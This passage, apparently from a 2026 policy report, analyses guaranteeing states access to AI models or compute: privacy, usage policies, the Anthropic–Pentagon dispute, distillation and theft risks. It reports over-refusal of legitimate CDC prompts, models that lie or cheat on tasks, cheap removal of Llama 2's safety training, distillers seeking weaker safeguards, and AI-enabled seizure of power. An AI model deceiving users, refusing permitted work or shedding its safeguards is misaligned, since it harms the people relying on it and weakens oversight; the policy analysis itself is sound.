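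The policy lists no exemption for governments, but American agencies can buy a separate product, Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* states that transcripts stay on the official's own computer and that the service doesn't log the content of requests. Anthropic says the product receives its latest commercial models, but it is unclear how the lack of logging fits with the 30-day rule when an agency uses Fable. The product is built to an American federal security standard, so a Kenyan ministry would probably have to apply for customer-held storage, as a bank does.

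OpenAI chose to keep offering zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across requests and gives OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff can't see the text unless the customer shares it. OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because American law requires it to report such material.

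Customer-held storage helps a foreign government less than it helps an American bank. In the beta, customers can use storage from Amazon or Google, and American courts can order either company to disclose data. The customer's keys would make a copied file unreadable, but the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to scan it. Anthropic may also be less willing to offer the arrangement to a government, because the customer receives the warnings. A bank can respond to a warning by investigating an employee, but a government using the model for an attack would be receiving a warning about itself.

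### Processing inside a sealed chip

Confidential computing can use a protected area of a chip's memory to hide a recipient state's records from the developer, as well as the developer's weights from the state.

When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The hospital's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the fingerprint of a program the hospital trusts. If they match, the hospital's computer and the protected area agree on an encryption key that exists nowhere else. The hospital then sends the encrypted record, and the chip decrypts it inside the protected area and encrypts the letter before sending it back.

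If the American government ordered the company to add a program that copied records, the fingerprint would change and the hospital's computer could refuse to send anything. A fingerprint identifies software but doesn't show that it is harmless, so the protection works only if someone the hospital trusts has examined the approved software. Apple publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute service so that outsiders can inspect it. A developer might hesitate to publish all the software that runs its best model, but it could let a few foreign experts examine the code under supervision.

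This protection slows processing only slightly. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a speed loss on Nvidia's H100 of less than 7% for most typical queries, and almost none for large models and long inputs. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip. On 1,000 H100s, a 7% loss would equal the work of 70 chips, worth about $1.2 million a year at $2 per chip per hour.

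The security is far from complete. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that let them forge the signed reports of Intel and AMD processors, and showed that this also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and the chip makers don't promise protection against that. But a data centre's owner has physical access, and a government can order the owner to provide it. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee or a remote thief, but much less well against the state where the server is.

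It also leaves the size and timing of messages visible, and a bug in the approved program could still leak records. Legal protection would also help. Estonia keeps backups of important government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. A 2017 agreement protects the data embassy from search, much as international law protects a diplomatic mission. A supplier state could promise the same protection for records processed under an access guarantee, though its intelligence agencies might not keep the promise.

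### Records on national machines

The clearest privacy advantage of guaranteed compute is that the hospital could run an open-weight model on chips in Nairobi, so it wouldn't have to send the record to a foreign company. An American court could then use the CLOUD Act to demand the record only if an American company managed the cluster.

Kenya would still depend on foreign chips, drivers and other software, any of which could contain a flaw or a backdoor. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Few states could check such a denial. Disconnecting the cluster from the internet would make it hard to send stolen records out, but it would also make updates slower and the cluster less convenient to use. A compute cap could again expose data to foreign readers, because some proposals would have inspectors'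 software scan prompts for banned research.

For many states, ordinary thieves are probably a bigger danger than chip makers. In June 2024, ransomware locked a temporary national data centre in Indonesia and disrupted more than 200 public bodies. Most of the data there had no backup. A large cloud company employs more security specialists than a small state can hire, so a state that brings its records home to reduce the risk of a foreign court order could make theft more likely.

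A national cluster also puts patients' records closer to their own government. In 2015, Kenya's president ordered officials to collect data on schoolchildren with HIV, and the High Court ruled the next year that the order violated the children's right to privacy. A patient with HIV may reasonably fear a local official more than an American one. A national cluster would need access logs that the ministry running it cannot alter, and an outside body with the power to read them.

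A state with even a few chips could use local and foreign models together. A small model in Nairobi would replace names, addresses and identity numbers with codes before sending the rest to a frontier model, and local software would restore the original details in the answer. This works well for a routine referral letter but badly for unusual cases. A rare disease, an age and a village may be enough to identify a patient, and anyone who follows Kenyan business would recognise the tax return of the country's largest phone company without the name.

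## When a foreign developer's usage policy acts as law

Even if Kenya kept every patient's name within the country, it would still need a foreign company's permission for much of what it wanted a model to do. Each developer publishes a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models. Developers write these policies mainly for businesses and private users, but they also bind police forces and welfare offices.

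### From a company's rule to a police station

Suppose Kenya's police want Claude to read burglary reports and suggest which ones detectives should pursue. Kenyan law might allow this, but Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement", including decisions to investigate.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make this rule binding by requiring customers and their users to follow both the usage policy and the company's list of supported countries. The policy also covers people who use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's app, so the police couldn't avoid it by buying software from a company in Nairobi.

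Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests, and filters can block others as they arrive. These measures sometimes stop legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the standard commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A Kenyan ministry might wait longer for such help.

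Developers review accounts to catch misuse that the filters miss. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of API traffic, followed by manual checks of projects that keep looking suspicious. Anthropic can warn a customer, slow its service, or suspend or close its account on suspicion of a violation alone. If all of Kenya's public bodies shared one account, misuse by the police could cut off the hospitals, so an access guarantee should give each body its own account.

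### Three policies compared

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) differ from Anthropic's rules on several subjects that governments usually decide for themselves:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | No decisions to "investigate, charge, arrest or detain" | Only after OpenAI's "review and approval" | No rule specific to police |
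| Surveillance | No tracking without consent, facial recognition or predictive policing | No "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | Nothing that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" |
| Elections | No deception or voter suppression | No "political campaigning" or lobbying | No deceptive claims about "governmental or democratic processes" |
| Military use | No weapons work or "battlefield management", unless a government contract allows it | Only after approval, with human judgment over the use of force | No rule specific to armed forces |
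| Medical advice | A "qualified person" must review it first | Needs "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | No harmful automated decisions without human supervision |
| Excluded countries and owners | Some countries, including China, and companies majority-owned from them | Some countries, including China | Some countries, including China |

A small Kenyan party could draft a campaign speech with Claude but not with ChatGPT, although campaigning is legal in Kenya. Google's policy is the shortest and gives the company the most discretion, since Google may make exceptions when the public benefit outweighs the harm.

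Anthropic's rules on medicine and welfare resemble government regulations. A qualified person must review Claude's diagnosis before a patient receives it. In a district with one doctor, this could leave patients with no advice, and a health ministry might reasonably prefer unsupervised advice to none. A welfare office may let Claude approve a benefit without review, but a person must check a refusal. This is a sensible way to protect claimants, but in most countries a parliament or ministry would decide whether to require it.

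The ownership rule affects a country's investment policy. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* excludes any organisation more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. If a Chinese company bought 51% of a Kenyan hospital chain, the chain's doctors would lose access to Claude even if every patient was Kenyan. Anthropic worries that such owners could distil its models or use them to help a hostile military.

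### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government fought Anthropic over two of these rules. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

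That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Officials thought a private company was claiming a veto over military operations. They became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

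On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused two days later. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security.

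On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began to end their use of Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

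Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts reviewed the case. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not change or shut down a model the department had already installed. The usage policy was therefore only a contractual promise on those systems.

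In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. The judges considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that even if the company could not alter an installed model, it would shape the next version through training, and the department could not use old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

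Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

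OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the contract prohibits using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* casts doubt on whether such terms add much to existing law, which has wide loopholes and includes rules that the department can change itself.

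### Whether a small state could push back

A developer can evidently refuse even the American military, if it is willing to risk the consequences. The government never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency had begun deploying the company's new Mythos model. But the government could replace Claude, frighten Anthropic's other customers and keep the company in court for months.

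Little of this power came from the department's own purchases. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of April. Kenya's example quota of 10 billion tokens a day would cost up to $52.6 million a year at list prices, more than half the agreement's maximum. But Kenya could not tell American companies whom to trade with. It could ban Claude at home, which would probably hurt Kenyan users more than Anthropic.

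Kenya would also be in a weaker technical position. Anthropic could not switch off the models on the department's systems, but it could close a Kenyan ministry's API account within minutes. A sealed copy on Kenyan machines would reduce this disadvantage.

Many recipient states could get better terms by negotiating together. Anthropic's policy already allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to "certain governmental customers", provided Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. A group of 50 states would have a much better chance of getting such a contract than Kenya alone.

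### Protection from governments, or rule by a foreign company

Usage policies can protect people when their own institutions fail to. Kenya's High Court took until 2016 to rule against the president's order to collect data on schoolchildren with HIV. Anthropic prohibits collecting health data without permission, so if officials had needed a model like Claude to compile the data, its developer could have stopped them immediately. A president can also dismiss a civil servant who refuses to help identify protesters, but not an engineer in San Francisco who does the same.

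This protection has gaps, especially for foreigners. Anthropic's rule for the Pentagon covered mass surveillance of Americans. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI defines domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or others within its jurisdiction. Neither rule would stop American agencies from using a model to analyse the messages of people in Nairobi. A government that wants to spy on its own people can also switch to an open-weight model, so a developer's refusal may only delay it or leave it with a worse tool.

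The objection to these rules is that Kenyans have no say in them. OpenAI acknowledges in the same principles that it "is not elected", and argues that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. Yet it decides which governments qualify as partners, and it can "narrow, suspend, or end" a partnership. It expects its decisions to build up "case law", which it promises to share within the company but does not promise to publish. OpenAI could therefore refuse a Kenyan official's request because of precedents the official cannot read.

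Developers can reply that any company may choose what it sells, and that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. This is a good answer while developers compete. Under an unequal cap, two or three licensed developers might all forbid the same use, and Kenya could not lawfully train a model of similar strength. Their policies would then have much the same effect in Kenya as law. The fewer developers a treaty licenses, the stronger the case for having it limit what they may forbid.

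### Shared rules and outside appeals

A treaty could set one list of forbidden uses for all public bodies. Most governments would probably accept a ban on helping to make biological weapons. They would find it harder to agree on a rule about surveillance, because the governments that most need restraining would help to write it. As a compromise, each developer could add a few prohibitions, provided it declared them before a state signed. Anthropic, for example, could keep its two restrictions, and Kenya would know about them before signing.

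The treaty should also require notice of changes. OpenAI announced its current policy 30 days before it took effect on 20 November 2026. The earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence work. The new version added law enforcement, so police forces already using OpenAI's models had a month to get approval or stop. Anthropic posted its latest revision at least three weeks before it took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. A public body may need six months to change a service, but developers would need an exception to the notice requirement for newly discovered dangers.

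A customer also needs to know why its request was refused. Anthropic notes that a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule. Without a reason, a clinic can't tell whether to rephrase its question, apply for looser filters or give up. Detailed reasons could help attackers get round the filters, so developers might share those reasons only with a vetted national official.

OpenAI lets users appeal, but it decides the appeals itself. Supplier and recipient states could appoint an outside panel to hear them. The panel would have to work much faster than the American courts, which had not settled Anthropic's case eight months after the designation. If a hospital lost service, the panel might have three days to decide. It could order a developer to restore an account or adjust a filter, but it could do less about refusals the model learned in training, since fixing those may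 require a new version of the model.

Developers might not accept such a panel. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep its surveillance rule, so it could well reject a guarantee that let outsiders overrule it on that subject.

### Rules that come with compute

A state that runs models on guaranteed chips would escape most of these rules. If it rented the chips, it would still have to follow the cloud company's terms, which typically forbid illegal activity and attacks on other computers. If it imported them, the export licence could set conditions like those in Qatar's deal, which mostly govern who may use the chips, whereas a usage policy governs what people may do with a model.

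DeepSeek's MIT licence imposes almost no conditions, but Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) binds users of a family of medical models and of any versions they adapt. Google may change the policy, so a hospital could break new rules by using a model it downloaded years earlier.

A developer's usage policy can also limit how a state uses its chips. OpenAI bars customers from using its models to prepare training data, or to score or rank answers, for models meant as alternatives to its own. The Apertus team relied on a Chinese model's ratings and would probably have needed OpenAI's permission to use an OpenAI model instead. Anthropic also requires permission to train any model on Claude's answers. A state that received both guarantees should therefore ask for written permission to use the foreign models in training its own.

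Rules on downloaded models are much harder to enforce. Google cannot see what a hospital does on its own machines, so somebody would have to report a breach, and Google might then have to sue in a Kenyan court. If the hospital used an API instead, Google could close its account and leave the hospital to appeal.

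## How each guarantee could spread dangerous capabilities

Some breaches of a developer's usage policy endanger people in other countries, while others, such as a hospital's, may harm the user's own patients. Guaranteed access would give more people a chance to misuse or copy a strong model, while guaranteed compute would let more governments build a dangerous model of their own or strip the safeguards from an existing one.

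### Misuse by people with permission

A supplier could keep out most ordinary criminals by limiting accounts to vetted public bodies, but a public body can itself misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions and spyware sellers, and some built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. A propaganda office might well qualify for guaranteed access as part of its government.

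Apart from one case of distillation, none of this misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Their safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the models were also newer and more expensive. The case of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is better evidence that safeguards matter. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Strong safeguards on one model are therefore of limited use if a similar model lacks them. A guarantee that covers several developers should hold them all to the same minimum standard for safeguards.

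Accounts with the fewest filters would be the riskiest. Kenya's cybersecurity agency needs a model that can find flaws in software, but a dishonest employee could use it to attack a foreign bank. The developer could reduce this risk by giving each employee a separate login and keeping a log that the agency cannot alter.

Officials might also sell their country's guaranteed access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A subsidised guarantee would make resale very profitable. If Kenya paid a tenth of the list price for its 10 billion tokens a day of Claude Fable 5.2, and a corrupt official resold them all at half the list price, the profit would be about $21 million a year. Buyers would take a risk too, since some resellers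 save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to AI companies.

However, a few dozen verified government accounts are much easier to watch than thousands of anonymous ones. For example, a tax office that started sending programming questions all night would stand out.

### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. They had generated over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. The company's September figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) brings together, are much higher:

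| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound". EconoTimes points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

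An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of what distillation can achieve. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full written reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a copy less capable, but the copy is still useful.

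Distillation is a particular problem under a compute cap, because the cap limits the operations in a training run, not the quality of the data. Suppose Kenya had both guarantees and spent its whole access quota on collecting answers. In ten days it would have 100 billion tokens of questions and answers. Training an open-weight model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than two days on 1,000 H100s. That is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of a finished model. The new model would probably be weaker than the licensed developer's model but stronger than anything Kenya could make from ordinary text with the same compute.

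This makes the two guarantees more dangerous together than apart. Kenya could collect the answers with access alone, but it would lack the chips to train on them. If it had only the chips, it would have to learn from weaker open models. Inspectors who checked only the number of operations would miss the problem, so they would also need to ask where the training data came from.

Developers can make distillation much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods seem to have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers can still move to a developer with weaker defences, which would gain the revenue Anthropic gave up. Under a cap with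 only two or three licensed developers, a treaty could remove that option by requiring them all to use the same defences.

Safeguards against misuse can also harm honest customers. Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. If each request takes 2,500 tokens, Kenya's quota covers 4 million requests a day, so the filters could wrongly block up to 4,000 of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A hospital mistakenly suspected of distillation could then get worse medical answers without knowing it. An access guarantee should require the developer to openly refuse requests from suspected distillers instead of altering the answers.

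### Theft from additional hosting sites

Each dedicated or sealed copy of a model in a recipient state is another place where someone could steal the weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights.

If each site had an independent 1% chance of having the model's weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 40% with 50 sites and about 5% with five regional sites. Real sites would share software, so one flaw could expose many of them at once. Since a thief needs only one copy, the developer has good reason to want several states to share a site, even though each state would then have less control over it.

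A compute cap would do little to stop the thief from using the model. A model as large as Kimi K2.6 fits on seven H100s, and the MIRI draft allows anyone to run up to 16 without monitoring. At the rate worked out earlier for a model with 100 billion active parameters, 16 chips could process about 1.4 billion tokens a day. That would be plenty for a criminal group, though far too little to serve a country.

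### Unsafe training and removed safeguards

A state that trains its own model must also build its own safeguards. A national laboratory with few staff might test its model badly, or skip testing to release it before a foreign competitor releases its own. A hostile government might train a model to attack other countries' computer systems.

A cap designed for general models could also miss a specialized one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. Kenya's 1,000 chips could complete a run of that size in three days. A cap that started at 10^26 FLOP would not require anyone to review the run. The MIRI draft would require inspectors to approve it, and they would have to understand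 the biology to judge it.

Removing safeguards is much easier than training a model. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing power to undo most of the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. No realistic cap would prevent that. Anyone can already rent a chip and do the same, so guaranteed compute adds little risk at this step. The extra danger is that a government with 1,000 chips could then use the altered model against thousands of targets at once.

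### Diverted and pooled chips

Chips can also go missing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Under a compute guarantee, small losses would add up. If 50 states each had 1,000 H100s and lost track of 2% of them, 1,000 chips would be missing. Someone who collected them all could use them to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month.

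States could also combine their allocations. Twenty states with 1,000 H100s each would have 20,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 145 days, while a single state would need almost eight years. This estimate excludes the time lost in communication between chips, which could be large if the chips stayed in twenty different countries.

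Twenty states might openly pool their chips for a legitimate purpose, such as training a better regional model within the cap, but they could then quickly exceed the cap. At full speed, the pool would reach 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, so inspectors who visited once a month could arrive after the banned run had finished.

The signs would depend on where the chips were. If the states moved them all to one building, it would need about 32 megawatts of power, and inspectors would find chips missing in twenty countries. If the chips stayed where they were, the sites would have to exchange results during training. One full copy of a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights is 200 gigabytes, which takes almost half an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Researchers have found ways to exchange results less often, but inspectors could still look for sites that repeatedly sent similar amounts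 of data at the same times.

The public might notice too, because government AI services in twenty countries would slow down or stop for months. The secret would also be harder to keep as more countries took part. If each of the twenty states had an independent 10% chance of producing an informant, the chance of at least one would be 88%. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed agreement would allow inspections within 24 hours of a credible warning. That would leave ample time to stop a 145-day run, but very little to stop one that passed the limit in 35 hours.

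### Better methods make old chips more powerful

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed allocation of chips can do the work of nine times as many after two years and 81 times as many after four. The table shows how long it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | 1,000 H100s | Twenty pooled allocations |
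|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 8 years | 145 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 months | 16 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 weeks | 2 days |

An allocation that looked harmless when the treaty was signed could therefore become dangerous even if no chips are added. After four years, one state could do in five weeks what would take twenty states almost five months today.

The actual rate is uncertain. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that it had reached about fourfold a year, which would mean a sixteenfold gain over two years. Later that year, Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress from 2012 to 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly than the usual estimates suggest. If this pattern continues, a state with 1,000 chips would gain less than the table shows, and the largest developers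 would gain more.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this progress combined with the falling price of chips. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance from the same budget, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and discover new abilities first.

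Leading developers' head start can make everyone safer. If one of them finds that its model can break into power grids, it can warn governments and help fix the flaws before weaker developers catch up. Under an equal cap, the leaders could not use bigger training runs to stay ahead, so this warning period might be much shorter. An unequal cap would preserve it, but only if the licensed developers told others what they had found. A warning also helps less in fields where attack is easier than defence, which Pilz and colleagues think may include biotechnology.

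Scher and colleagues give three reasons for banning research into better training methods. First, steady progress would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the unmonitored limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than two within two years to provide the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary consumer computers. Second, progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute, in which case the cap would not stop it.

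They think such a ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Guaranteed compute would increase that number, because it lets engineers learn by using chips, which is one of its main attractions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and would forbid members to fund, teach or host banned research anywhere. A Kenyan laboratory might therefore be allowed to train a Swahili model with approved methods but not to invent a better training method. This would protect the cap but take away much of the technological independence that a compute guarantee is meant to provide.

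### Idle compute and unused techniques

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead publish new methods, even those governments forbid, while the number of chips kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this could make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous.

The concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Plan A would pause software progress around 2030, before this could happen. But by Forethought's reading of the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using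 all the forbidden techniques at once.

More countries could also do this. Forethought reports that the share of compute held outside the United States and China would rise from 12% before the deal to 45% in 2040. If one project could reach superintelligence within a week, each government might be tempted to go first out of fear that another would.

The AI Futures Project's main safeguard is to keep each power's data centres within the other's reach, so that either could destroy them if it detected cheating. Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and the explosion could be over by then. A president would also have to choose between destroying most of both countries' computing power and joining the race with it intact. Any other country with enough chips would complicate the threat. For example, some of Europe's data centres might be within China's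 reach but not America's, so America would have to trust China to destroy them.

Another defence of Plan A is that progress through more chips is safer than progress through new methods. Developers with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in readable text, while those short of compute have more reason to use models that reason in numbers people cannot read. Forethought accepts that this is a big advantage. It also concedes that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster would add little risk. But if the risk without the plan were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make things much worse.

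Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that their economies depended on. However, better software can leak to secret projects. The MIRI draft restricts both research and training but lets existing chips remain, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could therefore break out quickly. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain. The draft keeps the chips because people would lose too many benefits without them.

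How strongly Forethought's objection applies to a compute guarantee depends heavily on the size of the allocations. If 200 states each received 1,000 H100s, the total would be 200,000, a third of what the smallest of the five developers tracked by Epoch AI used at the end of 2025. Inspectors could probably handle that many chips. A guaranteed share of world compute that grew every year would be much riskier, especially if the recipients could also read every new method. Restricting the chips to inference might not help, because automated researchers are models that run on inference chips.

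### Danger from too few developers

A supplier could avoid many of these risks by offering access to models and keeping the chips. But then a few developers would control all the strongest models, and a mistake by one of them could expose every government using its model to the same hidden flaws. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users or cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. A state with its own compute could at least run other models and compare their answers.

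The people who control AI models are also a risk, which is why the AI Futures Project wants many countries to have strong models. A company executive or president who controlled the only strong model could use it to seize power at home and threaten to cut off access for anyone abroad who objected.

Sharing compute doesn't always make domination less likely, though. Plan A would raise China's share of world compute from 8% to 20% and publish the methods that keep American companies ahead. Forethought fears that if the deal then failed, China could win the race and its leader could become a global dictator. A critic of the United States could make a similar argument about American dominance. Both dangers come from giving one government enough compute to overpower the others, which an allocation of 1,000 chips would not do.

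A small allocation of computing power could let a state's researchers test open models, look for hidden biases and keep a basic service running, though it would not let the state compete with the leaders. These researchers would still need permission to examine the closed models that matter most. A treaty could therefore reduce the danger of concentration by giving outside experts the right to inspect licensed developers' models, without giving every country enough chips to train one.

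### What a supplier can undo

A developer can close an account in minutes, but it cannot retrieve answers that a user has already saved to train another model. Those answers lose value as better models appear. Chips are harder to take back than model access, but inspectors can find them if they know where to look, and the chips eventually wear out.

Copied weights, by contrast, spread quickly and are hard to recall. A 500-gigabyte model takes a little over an hour to send over a one-gigabit line, and the recipient can make as many further copies as it likes. Dennis and colleagues note that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. If someone found a dangerous ability in a model that widespread, its developer could publish a safer version but could not make anyone delete the old one. Similarly, a state that trained a model on guaranteed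 chips could keep the weights even if inspectors removed every chip.

A cautious supplier would therefore start with API access, add chips once inspections proved reliable, and hand over weights only after thorough testing. A recipient would want the tests and dates for each step in writing, since the supplier could otherwise keep finding reasons to delay the chips.

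## How each kind of supply can be cut off

In June 2026 the US government ended foreign access to two AI models in a single evening. It has no known way to do the same to chips that another country has already installed. If a supplier stops sending chips, most of the harm to the recipient comes over months and years.

### The June 2026 suspension

Earlier that month, foreign access had been growing. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, whose members use the company's strongest cybersecurity model to find flaws in important software. That model, Mythos Preview, was first shared in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members, including power, water and healthcare organisations, had to meet security requirements first. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*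 lists 14 of the countries, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa.

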